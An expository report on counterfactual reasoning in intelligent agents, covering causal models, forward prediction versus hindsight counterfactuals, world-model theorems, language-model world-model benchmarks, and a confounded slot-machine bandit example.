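# Counterfactual reasoning in intelligent agents: imagining the consequences of actions and attributing outcomes in hindsight

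## What a counterfactual is and how a causal model answers one

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Counterfactuals matter to any agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, most plainly after a failure. Suppose a small unmanned boat has to cover a certain distance, chooses a gentle motor setting, and stops short. The setting may have been a bad choice, or it may have been sensible but the current was against the boat that day. To find out which, the agent has to work out where it would have stopped on that trip, in the same water, with a higher setting.

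Nobody can rerun the failed trip. Predicting before a trip where the boat will end up if it pushes harder is easier, because the boat can try the stronger push on enough trips to find out. Those trials don't settle what would have happened on the failed trip, because that also depends on the water conditions at the time, which nobody observed.

### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers came to counterfactuals by studying what ordinary sentences mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits Nelson Goodman (1947) with the problem that later theories had to solve. Anyone who evaluates "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" imagines the match being struck but holds other facts fixed, such as the oxygen in the room, the dry match head and the lack of strong wind. They cannot hold every other fact fixed, because one of those facts is that the match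 stayed unlit. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but noticed that this is circular, because identifying those facts requires already knowing what would be true if the match were struck.

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analyzed counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, ranked by how closely they resemble the actual world. They held that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the most similar worlds where A holds. This explains why adding a detail to A can change whether the conditional is true. In the most similar worlds where someone strikes the match, there is oxygen and the match lights. If we add that the room is airless, the most similar worlds are ones where it doesn't light.

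The answer then depends on how possible worlds are ranked, and everyday resemblance turned out to be a poor guide to that ranking. Kit Fine (1975) offered the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". It sounds true, but a world where Nixon presses the button and a faulty wire prevents the war is far more like ours than a world in ruins is, so a ranking by overall resemblance makes the sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 with an order of priorities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The priorities are, in order, to avoid large and widespread breaches of natural law, to keep the longest possible stretch of exact agreement with actual history, and to avoid even small breaches. Approximate resemblance after that stretch counts for little or nothing. In effect, one keeps the past, makes the smallest change that brings about the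 "if" clause, and works out what follows under the laws of nature.

Even so, speakers often hold later facts fixed too. Someone declines a bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend remarks that the bet would have won. The friend is holding the result of the toss fixed, although the toss came after the refusal. The boat's question likewise requires holding fixed the current that ran after the boat chose its push.

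### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the ranking of worlds with a set of equations. Economists had already used the central operation, which represents an action from outside a system by altering one of the system's equations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) traces this operation to Trygve Haavelmo (1943) and Herbert Simon (1953), and notes that Strotz and Wold (1960) called it "wiping out". Pearl's *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010) presents his models as a generalization of those that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s.

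A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its causes and certain hidden factors. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the current standard definition, which has four parts. To illustrate these parts, suppose a boat chooses a motor push A of 3 or 5 km, the distance the motor would carry it in still water. A current that the boat cannot see adds or removes up to 2 km. The trip succeeds if the boat travels at least 4 km.

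- The hidden factors, U, are the unobserved circumstances of an event. The literature calls them exogenous variables or noise. Here U is the current, and its value is −2, 0 or +2 km.
- The variables inside the model are the push A and the distance Y that the boat travels.
- Each of these variables has its own equation. For the distance it is Y = A + U. For the push it is the boat's policy, its rule for choosing. Say the boat tosses a coin at the dock; the coin is then a second hidden factor, unconnected with the current.
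- A probability distribution covers the hidden factors. The three currents are equally likely, at 1/3 each.

The equations are deterministic, so the values of the hidden factors U determine every other variable, and all the uncertainty in the model is about U. Bareinboim and colleagues call one setting of the hidden factors a unit. In medicine a unit is a patient, and in the boat example it is a single trip.

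An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Pearl's notation for setting the push to 5 is do(A = 5). In the model, this replaces the equation for A with A = 5 and leaves the other equations and the distribution of U unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with a pair of dice. An observer sees only the sum and the difference of the two numbers rolled. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, since both dice must show a one. If the observer instead misreports the sum as 2, whatever it actually was, the dice don't change, and the chance that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

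For the boat, running both interventions under each current gives the whole of what the model implies about success:

| Current U | Probability | Distance with push 3 | Distance with push 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 km | 1/3 | 1 km (fails) | 3 km (fails) |
| 0 km | 1/3 | 3 km (fails) | 5 km (succeeds) |
| +2 km | 1/3 | 5 km (succeeds) | 7 km (succeeds) |

Reading down a column gives a forward prediction, the distribution of outcomes to expect if the boat takes an action, averaged over the currents that may occur. One adds up the probabilities of the currents under which the trip succeeds:

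P(Y ≥ 4 | do(A = 3)) = 1/3

P(Y ≥ 4 | do(A = 5)) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

Reading across a row shows what the two pushes would do on the same trip. Write Y₃ for the distance the boat would travel with push 3, and Y₅ for the distance with push 5. Both are functions of the same U, so the model assigns probabilities to statements about both. In Bareinboim and colleagues' formulation, the probability that several statements are true together is the sum of the probabilities of every setting of the hidden factors that makes them all true. The probability that push 3 fails and push 5 succeeds, P(Y₃ < 4, Y₅ ≥ 4), is therefore 1/3, because this happens only when the current is 0. On every other trip, both pushes succeed or both fail, so the choice between them affects success only when the current is 0.

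This is also how the model deals with Goodman's problem. The hidden factors stay fixed, as do all the equations except the one that the intervention replaces, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Whoever writes the model has already decided what to hold fixed. This removes the circularity, but the accuracy of the answer now depends on the accuracy of the equations.

### Four questions about one boat

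With the model in place, the questions an agent might ask about a push of 5 separate cleanly.

| Kind of question | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | On trips where the boat pushes 5, how often does it succeed? | P(Y ≥ 4 given A = 5) |
| Intervention | If I push 5, will I succeed? | P(Y ≥ 4 given do(A = 5)) |
| What-if counterfactual | I have chosen 3. What if I had chosen 5? | P(Y₅ ≥ 4 given A = 3) |
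| Hindsight counterfactual | I chose 3 and fell short. What if I had chosen 5? | P(Y₅ ≥ 4 given A = 3 and Y < 4) |

For this boat, the answer to the first three questions is 2/3. The coin at the dock is independent of the current, so we learn nothing about the current from seeing a push of 5 or from knowing that the boat chose 3. The three answers can differ when a confounder, an unobserved common cause, influences both the push and the outcome. The fourth answer differs from 2/3 even without a confounder, because a boat that chose 3 and fell short did not have the favourable current. To find it, we first infer the hidden factors from the outcome, a step called abduction, and then apply the intervention and predict the result.

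Pearl's scheme has three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). The usual examples are medical. An association question is what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, an intervention question is whether my headache will go if I take aspirin, and a counterfactual question is whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives "What if I had acted differently" as the typical question of the counterfactual level and ties that level to retrospective reasoning, which suggests that an outcome is already known.

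The formal definition is broader than the informal description. Park and Lee's summary table represents Pearl's third level by a quantity that conditions on both an action and its outcome. But their text gives the example of the distribution of outcomes under one treatment among people who actually received another, which involves no observed outcome. Statisticians have long used this distribution to define the effect of treatment on the treated. It answers a what-if question, and Pearl's third level groups such questions with hindsight questions.

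Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, distinguish what-if queries from hindsight queries. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its policy from rewards. Their running example is a player deciding whether to shoot at goal. "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" is a what-if query, but it becomes a hindsight query when preceded by "I failed to score." The two kinds of query differ only in the evidence given. Their general wording is the same, "What if I had chosen A instead of B?", which partly explains why people confuse them.

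They also show how the four kinds of query nest. A hindsight query specifies an action, an outcome and an alternative action. Without the outcome, it becomes a what-if query. Removing the actual action as well leaves an ordinary question about an intervention, and removing the intervention leaves a conditional probability. The distinction between what-if and hindsight queries matters because they require different information. Schulte and Poupart prove that when an agent learns from its own experience and knows what prompted its actions, conditional probabilities answer the other three kinds of query. Even then, they do not in general answer hindsight queries.

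### What experiments leave open

In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at a lower level do not determine all the answers at a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

One of their examples concerns a patient who took a treatment and died. In a perfect trial of the treatment, half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated patients. Two models fit this result equally well. In the first, the treatment does nothing, and a hidden factor determines in advance whether each patient recovers. In the second, half of all patients recover only if treated, and the other half recover only if left untreated. The models make the same predictions for every observation and experiment, so a larger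 trial would not help to choose between them. But under the first model the patient would have died anyway, while under the second the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

If no experiment can tell the models apart, one might conclude that the difference between them isn't real. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that writers have doubted whether the third level is meaningful, citing the statistician Philip Dawid (2000). They reply that anyone who accepts that a structural causal model describes the situation has already accepted that questions at all three levels have definite answers, whether or not anyone can discover them. That seems right, but a sceptic can still deny that such a model describes the situation.

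The theorem has exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that in a fully deterministic model, the experimental facts settle the counterfactual ones. If the current were always 0, the boat could learn every outcome from one trip with each push, because the same push would always produce the same outcome. When hidden factors vary, getting from experimental facts to counterfactual ones requires assumptions about the mechanism. The rows of the boat's table come from the equation Y = A + U, and no number of trips could have supplied them without it.

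### Loose and strict uses of the word

Writers on AI often use "counterfactual" for any action that a system imagines, and there are decent reasons to do so. Philosophers also apply the word to sentences about open possibilities, such as "If Bob were to dance, Leland would dance", and even to some whose "if" clause is true. For example, a doctor may reason that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing, and conclude that Jones took arsenic. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that would most likely bring about good outcomes, is on many accounts a theory about counterfactuals in this broad sense. Also, an agent that compares several actions won't take most of them, so most of what it imagines ends up contrary to fact. And since Pearl's top level contains the lower ones, any question about an intervention can be rephrased as a counterfactual.

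As a result, the same word covers tasks of very different difficulty. Schulte and Poupart quote Levine and colleagues (2020) as saying that "offline reinforcement learning is about making and answering counterfactual queries". Offline learning means learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, often someone else's, and the usual aim is to predict how a new policy would perform from now on. This forward prediction may be hard to make from such records, but it does not require working out how any one recorded episode would have ended under different actions.

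Both usages can occur in a single document. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) discusses world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Its section on counterfactual reasoning uses the term strictly, for what would have happened in the same episode had one decision been different. A model that replays a robot's grasp from another direction, for example, must not silently change the object's mass or friction. Without a sound inference about the hidden factors, according to the paper, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". Elsewhere, the paper describes planning as "counterfactual search over beliefs" and calls the futures an agent imagines before acting counterfactuals, even though no past episode is involved.

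In the rest of this report, "forward prediction" means predicting the consequences of an action before acting, even if the agent then does something else. A what-if counterfactual uses the action the agent chose or intended, but not any outcome. A hindsight counterfactual also uses the outcome and concerns the one event that occurred. The boat needs only forward prediction to compare pushes of 3 and 5 at the dock, where 5 is better by 2/3 to 1/3. Deciding whether the gentle push was to blame for the trip that fell short requires a hindsight counterfactual.

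## Imagining the consequences of an action before taking it

The boat at the dock could compare its two settings because it had the equation for distance and the odds of each current, but most agents have to learn how their surroundings respond. They can store what they learn in a policy, which maps observations and goals directly to an action, or in a world model, which requires a further calculation to choose an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit world model.

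### Planning with a world model

An agent that plans with a world model puts forward prediction to use in four steps.

1. It proposes some actions, or sequences of actions.
2. It runs the model on each one to predict which outcomes may follow and how likely they are.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes against its goal.
4. It takes the action with the best average score, observes the result, and usually starts again from the new situation.

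Suppose a successful trip is worth V to the boat and each kilometre of push uses fuel worth 1. The model predicts success with probability 1/3 for push 3 and 2/3 for push 5, so their scores are V/3 − 3 and 2V/3 − 5. If V is 9, the scores are 0 and 1, so the boat pushes 5. If V is 3, the scores are −2 and −3, so a boat that has to make the trip pushes 3. The two settings tie when V is 6.

The boat didn't have to learn anything new when the value of the trip changed, because only the scoring changed. A boat that had learned only the habit of pushing 5 would have kept pushing 5.

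Longer plans are harder because there are more sequences to compare and prediction errors accumulate. With two settings and ten legs there are 1,024 sequences, so planners usually try only some of them. A model that predicts each leg correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. As Zhu describes, an agent can also improve its policy by practising inside a world model, and then act without planning at the moment of decision.

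### When logged experience misleads a planner

Planning works only if the model predicts what will happen when the agent itself acts. A model that learns from records of someone else's behaviour may not predict this. Suppose the boat learns from the logs of human pilots, who could see the current and used push 5 only when it was against them. The boat can't see the current, and the logs don't record it.

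| Current (not in the logs) | Pilots' push | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 km | 5 | 3 km | fails |
| 0 km | 3 | 3 km | fails |
| +2 km | 3 | 5 km | succeeds |

In the logs, push 5 never succeeds and push 3 succeeds half the time. A planner that treats these frequencies as predictions will choose push 3 and succeed on 1/3 of its trips, although push 5 would have succeeded on 2/3. The current is a confounder because an adverse current both made the pilots push hard and stopped them short.

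More logs of the same kind would only make the boat more confident in the wrong answer. Song and Cai (2026) prove this more generally in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. A predictor fitted to passive records converges on the average outcome in those records. If a confounder makes that average differ from the average under intervention, the square of the difference remains in the predictor's error no matter how much data it gets. For push 5, the average distance is 3 km in the logs and 5 km over all currents, so the boat's squared error stays 4 km² above the level that the unseen current makes unavoidable.

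Adding the current to the logs would remove the confounding, but the pilots never used push 5 in still water, the one condition where the choice of push decides whether the trip succeeds. To predict what push 5 would do there, the boat needs either the equation Y = A + U or some trips of its own.

If the boat makes its own trips and picks each push by tossing the coin at the dock, the frequencies it records are the right ones for predicting what a push will do. This is an instance of Schulte and Poupart's result that, for an agent learning from its own experience, conditional probabilities are enough to answer every question except those asked in hindsight. Their argument relies on the lemma that observing an action and setting it give the same probabilities once we condition on everything that directly influenced the action. They argue that an agent exploring for itself can condition on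 all these influences because it has access to whatever its choices depended on.

Their worked example is a player who shoots only when fit and close to the goal, and who scores only if both conditions hold and the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each fit half the time. A coach who can't see whether the player is fit finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach ordered a shot every time the player was close, only a quarter would go in, because the player would be unfit half the time. Players learning from their own experience know whether they are fit, and a fit player close to the goal scores half the time, whether they chose to shoot or were ordered to.

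Learning from others avoids this kind of confounding when the learner has the information that the actor used. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by learning from the games of masters, and in Go everyone sees the whole board. But an agent can confound its own data if its choices depend on something its learning process does not record. An autopilot that adjusted the throttle in response to drift but kept no record of the drift would have the same problem as the coach.

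The lemma doesn't help with hindsight questions, because it is about the causes of the action. The boat can't infer what the water was doing on that trip from knowing why it pushed 3.

### Does competence require a world model?

The boat could learn by trial and error that push 5 works better without ever predicting a distance, so perhaps agents don't need world models at all. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without an internal representation of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue against Brooks in *General agents contain world models*, but grant that later systems have largely supported his view by learning a wide range of tasks without an explicit model.

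The formal replies to Brooks assume only that an agent performs well on many tasks, and show how to work out a model of the environment from its choices. In the fuel example, if an observer knows the price of fuel and sees the boat switch from push 3 to push 5 when the trip's value passes 6, the observer can work out how much the boat estimates the harder push adds to its chance of success. The harder push costs 2 more in fuel, so the estimated increase must be 2/6, or 1/3. If the boat does choose well at every value of V, the true increase is also 1/3.

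*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies this idea to agents that must adapt to interventions on their environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and choose well after each one. For example, a forecaster must guess each day whether the current is adverse, and someone forces an adverse current on a known fraction q of days and leaves the other days alone. If the natural chance of an adverse current is 1/3, the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when q reaches 1/4, because the overall chance is then 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. An observer who doesn't know the natural chance can calculate it from the value of q at which the forecaster switches.

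Richens and Everitt prove that, with enough mixtures of this kind, all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that affect the agent's score can be recovered from its optimal choices, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove that, conversely, an approximate causal model is enough for near-optimal choices after such changes.

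Their theorem applies only to decisions that don't change the environment, such as forecasts and classifications, so it excludes most of what agents do. Its premise is also demanding, because requiring good choices after every intervention comes close to requiring causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues later made a similar point about interpretability tests based on sensible behaviour under interventions.

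Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their definitions are as follows.

- The environment has finitely many states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each a state to reach or an action to take, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
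- An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.
- A world model is an estimate of the probabilities P with a known limit on its error.

One can estimate the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent must repeatedly return to s and take action a, and it succeeds if s′ follows at most r times or if s′ follows more than r times. Its choice of action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If s′ follows 70% of the time and there are 100 trials, a good agent pursues "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 70. Dividing the value of r at the switch by the number of trials gives an estimate of P. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off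 the estimate can be.

The resulting estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. At depth 501, the error is at most 0.1 even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. If P = 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability, so an agent could meet the definition of competence and still treat an accident with that probability as impossible.

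Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Still, the average error of the recovered model fell with depth at about the rate the bound predicts.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve with its very next step, even an optimal policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. A boat whose only goal is to arrive will push 5 whether the chances are 2/3 against 1/3 or 0.9 against 0.1.

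The theorem allows for a general agent built as Brooks recommended, with no component identifiable as a world model. In the theorem, "contain" means that the policy determines the model, so anyone with full access to the policy could calculate the probabilities. A general agent must have the information in a world model, but as Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't follow that the agent uses the model to plan.

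### Weaker assumptions about the agent

No real agent is equally good at everything, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases an objection on this. It proves that any deterministic, memoryless agent that is less than optimal will break the failure-rate condition on some sufficiently deep goal, for any δ below 1. For example, if an agent's chance of succeeding at one step is 90% of the best possible, and a goal requires 22 independent repetitions of that step, the agent's chance of achieving the goal is about a tenth of the best possible.

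This weakens the claim that an agent that mostly fails must have an excellent model if its goals are long enough, because few agents would satisfy the condition at great depth. It doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and allows agents to remember what they have done.

Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.043 at depth 51, less than half the earlier figure. But it levels off at about 0.031 as depth grows, while the 2025 bound keeps falling. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check what an agent knows but not to learn anything new about the environment.

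*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes more of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, it needs a low shortfall only on average, and it need not see the full state of the environment. Nayebi treats each task as a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has a 75% chance, the right bet wins 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%, so an agent that bets wrongly with probability w falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction 2w/3. If its average shortfall on such bets is 0.1, it bets wrongly at most 15% of the time.

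When the agent can't see everything, the same reasoning shows that it needs memory. Suppose the boat's latest position reading is identical on two trips, but earlier readings show it drifting backwards on one and forwards on the other. Its chance of arriving is 25% on the first trip and 75% on the second. A boat with the same memory on both trips must bet the same way on both, and its average shortfall is 1/3. Any boat that does better must remember something from the earlier readings that distinguishes the two trips.

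Simple bets show only whether the agent considers an event more or less likely than not, and Nayebi proves that the same bets can be optimal in different environments. To recover the probabilities, one has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary those odds. This works even when the event follows a single action, as in the fuel example. One-step agents can therefore choose well without a model only when their goals are all-or-nothing. When the stakes vary finely, they need to know the probabilities, or at least the differences between them.

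### What competence does not supply

These theorems recover only the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that experiments do not, in general, determine counterfactuals, and Nayebi shows that this limit remains even when the recovered transition probabilities are exact.

Two models of the boat can give the same success rates, 1/3 for push 3 and 2/3 for push 5, but differ about individual trips. In the first, the one with the three currents, every trip that succeeds with push 3 would also succeed with push 5. In the second, push 5 succeeds on exactly those trips where push 3 fails. Because the rates are the same, a planner would choose the same push with either model, whatever the trip was worth. The models differ in their coupling, which is how they match each outcome of one action with the outcome the other action would have had in the same event. After a failed trip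 with push 3, only the second model implies that push 5 would certainly have worked. Success at forward-looking tasks would therefore never correct an agent that had the wrong coupling.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can also pursue every goal optimally without some forward causal knowledge, such as which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other, whereas the adaptive agents in the 2024 theorem have to know this. They suggest that world models could support reasoning about counterfactuals, intent and attribution, but only "with additional structural assumptions". A competent agent may lack those assumptions or have incorrect ones.

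### Language-model agents that predict before they act

Language models now work as agents that run commands, search the web and operate apps, and researchers have begun to train them explicitly as world models. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of software environment. Each model takes the session so far and the agent's next action, such as a shell command or a tap on a phone screen, and predicts in text what the environment will return.

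Another language model then compared these predictions with the real responses and scored them out of 100. The larger of the two models averaged 58.7, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged 58.3. Search was the hardest environment to predict, with no model scoring above 38.

The test most directly relevant to acting used a smaller model with 35 billion parameters. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on prediction alone, one step at a time and without tools. It then ran as an agent on seven benchmarks with no further training.

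| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | harder software tasks | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (accuracy per item) | collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | everyday digital tasks | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | everyday digital tasks | 39.8 | 49.4 |
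| BFCL v4 | calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training did not include the kinds of task in the last three benchmarks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the model had to get a mail server to accept messages for a mailing list. Before the training, it wrongly predicted that the server would route a message before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept adjusting the routing until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted the correct order and fixed the list of recipients instead. Across Terminal-Bench, the predictions the model stated in its reasoning were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training.

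The gains are large and consistent, but the comparison doesn't isolate their cause. It has no third model trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning on a different task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* notes that predicting an environment also exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the ability to handle long documents, any of which could have contributed. The accuracy figures also cover only the turns in which the model stated a prediction. In the mail-server case, though, a better prediction clearly led to a better action.

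*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports on agents that practised inside the simulated environments. Practice in invented worlds raised an agent's WideSearch score from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine reached 45.6. The designers had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open pages and read them. When an agent practised using software tools, its score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 if the simulator lacked such detailed instructions, but rose to 36.1 if it had them. Practice inside a world model helps only if the model has enough information about the starting situation.

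Models that learn from recorded sessions could in principle have the same problem as the boat with the pilots' logs. Records of AI agents are fairly safe by Schulte and Poupart's criterion, because they contain everything the agent saw before acting. Recordings of people at a terminal, which were also in the training data, are riskier. A person may restart a server because a colleague mentioned a fault, but the transcript will show only the restart and what followed.

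Song and Cai tested whether telling language-model agents about causal links would help them. They gave the agents a plain record of events, a list of causal links recovered from data, or a list of the true links. On API-Bank, a benchmark where tasks have an explicit sequence, such as logging in before changing an order, the success rates were 3.61%, 4.64% and 5.67%, respectively. If the 582 runs were divided equally among the three conditions, these rates represent 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

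In a simulated retail service, lists of causal links made agents perform worse until the researchers added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal. With that instruction, the lists helped. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, Song and Cai varied how many of the listed links were correct, from none to all. Success rates were 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%, in that order, so an agent with a completely wrong list did about as well as one with a mostly correct list.

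## What an agent's own choice reveals to it

A planner treats its next action as an input it can set freely. The boat tries push 3 in its model, then push 5, and compares the predictions. This works because the boat learns nothing about the water from its own choice. Other agents can learn about their situation from what they choose. A gambler's urge to play a particular slot machine may depend on the same hidden conditions as the payout, so the urge is evidence about those conditions. A program that can read its own code may be able to prove which action it will take, and must then work out what would follow from an action it is certain not to take.

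### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) invented a casino in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* to show how much such an urge can be worth. In a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly picks among options whose payouts it doesn't know. This casino has two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. Its owners have found that two facts together predict which one a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk, and whether a machine is blinking its lights. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers don't know that either affects them. The owners fit the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness, and set the chance of winning accordingly.

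| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row the gambler is drawn to the worse machine. Gamblers who choose their own machine win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, or 15% overall. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors pay random gamblers to play a machine picked at random. They find a rate of exactly 30% on both machines, since each of the last two columns averages 0.30. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win at half the required rate.

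Neither the customers' results nor the inspectors' show a difference between the machines. In simulations, standard bandit algorithms, which learn by trying each machine and tracking its payouts, found the better machine no more often than random choice would. The difference appears only when we group the payouts by which machine the gambler was inclined to play.

| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
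| Inclined to M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Inclined to M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A gambler who always acts against the inclination wins 45% of the time. The inspectors' 30% comes from the same table. Half of the people they sent to M1 were already inclined to play it and half were not, so the win rate was (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.45) = 0.30. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) retell the story in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* and at one point print 0.15 as the payout for ignoring the inclination, but their table of payouts by intention yields 0.30.

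Each entry in the table answers a what-if counterfactual. The top right entry is the average result that gamblers about to play M1 would get if they played M2 instead. This average isn't conditioned on the outcome of the gambler's play, so the gambler can use it before pulling the lever.

### Choosing in the light of an intention

The usual decision rule picks the action a with the highest average reward under intervention, E[Y given do(A = a)], where E stands for an average. In the casino, the agent needs a rule that also accounts for its intended action a′ and picks the a with the highest E[Yₐ given A = a′]. The 2015 paper named this the regret decision criterion, and the 2026 introduction calls it the counterfactual decision criterion.

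Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best rule of this kind never does worse than the best rule that ignores intentions. The proof is short. An agent that may consult its intention is also free to disregard it, so every rule of the ordinary kind is still on the menu. In symbols, with the sums running over intended actions:

maxₐ Σ P(a′) E[Yₐ given A = a′] ≤ Σ P(a′) maxₐ E[Yₐ given A = a′]

The left side is the reward from the best single action, and the right side is the reward from the best action for each intention. In the casino they are 0.30 and 0.45. The two sides are equal when no confounder links the intention to the outcome, or when the same action is best whatever the agent intended.

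A second example from the 2015 paper shows that observed choices and randomized trials can both mislead. Gamblers who choose M1 win 40% of the time and those who choose M2 win 15%, so M1 looks far better. A randomized trial reverses the order, with 35% for M1 and 37.5% for M2. Yet people drawn to M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and people drawn to M2 would win 30% of the time on M1. Both groups do best on the machine they are not drawn to, and this strategy wins 45% of the time overall, more than always playing either machine.

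With two machines, a gambler can work out the payoff from switching without an experiment that records players' intentions. Observation of the casino floor shows that people drawn to M1 win on it 15% of the time and make up half the customers. The inspectors' trial shows that M1 pays out 30% of the time on average. If x is the rate at which M1 pays out to people drawn to M2, then 0.30 = (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × x), so x is 0.45. With three machines, the equation would have two unknown payoffs and could not be solved for either.

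Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose an experiment that works for any number of options:

1. Let the gambler deliberate as usual, and interrupt just before the lever is pulled.
2. Record the machine that the gambler was about to play.
3. Pick a machine at random, play it and record the result.
4. Average the results separately for each pair of intended and played machines.

An ordinary randomized trial also assigns people by coin flip, but it discards what each person would have chosen. Here, the gamblers about to play M1 have the mix of drunkenness and blinking lights that leads people to M1, and within that group the coin flip is independent of both. The average payout for gamblers who intended to play M1 but were assigned M2 therefore estimates the counterfactual, which is what gamblers who would choose M1 would have won on M2.

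A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, objected that if the player can observe the intention before acting, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a familiar problem in which the agent sees some relevant information before each choice. The authors agreed that a contextual algorithm would succeed if it treated the intention as context, and described that as the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for separating the intended action from the executed one, and for showing how to use records of people who acted on their inclinations.

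Their simulations support this. Over 1,000 rounds in the casino, a standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than the best possible play, consistent with an expected loss of 0.15 wins per round. An algorithm that treated the intention as context fell short by 11 wins, and one that also started from records of the casino floor fell short by about 1. Most of the improvement came from using the intention, and the rest came from the extra data.

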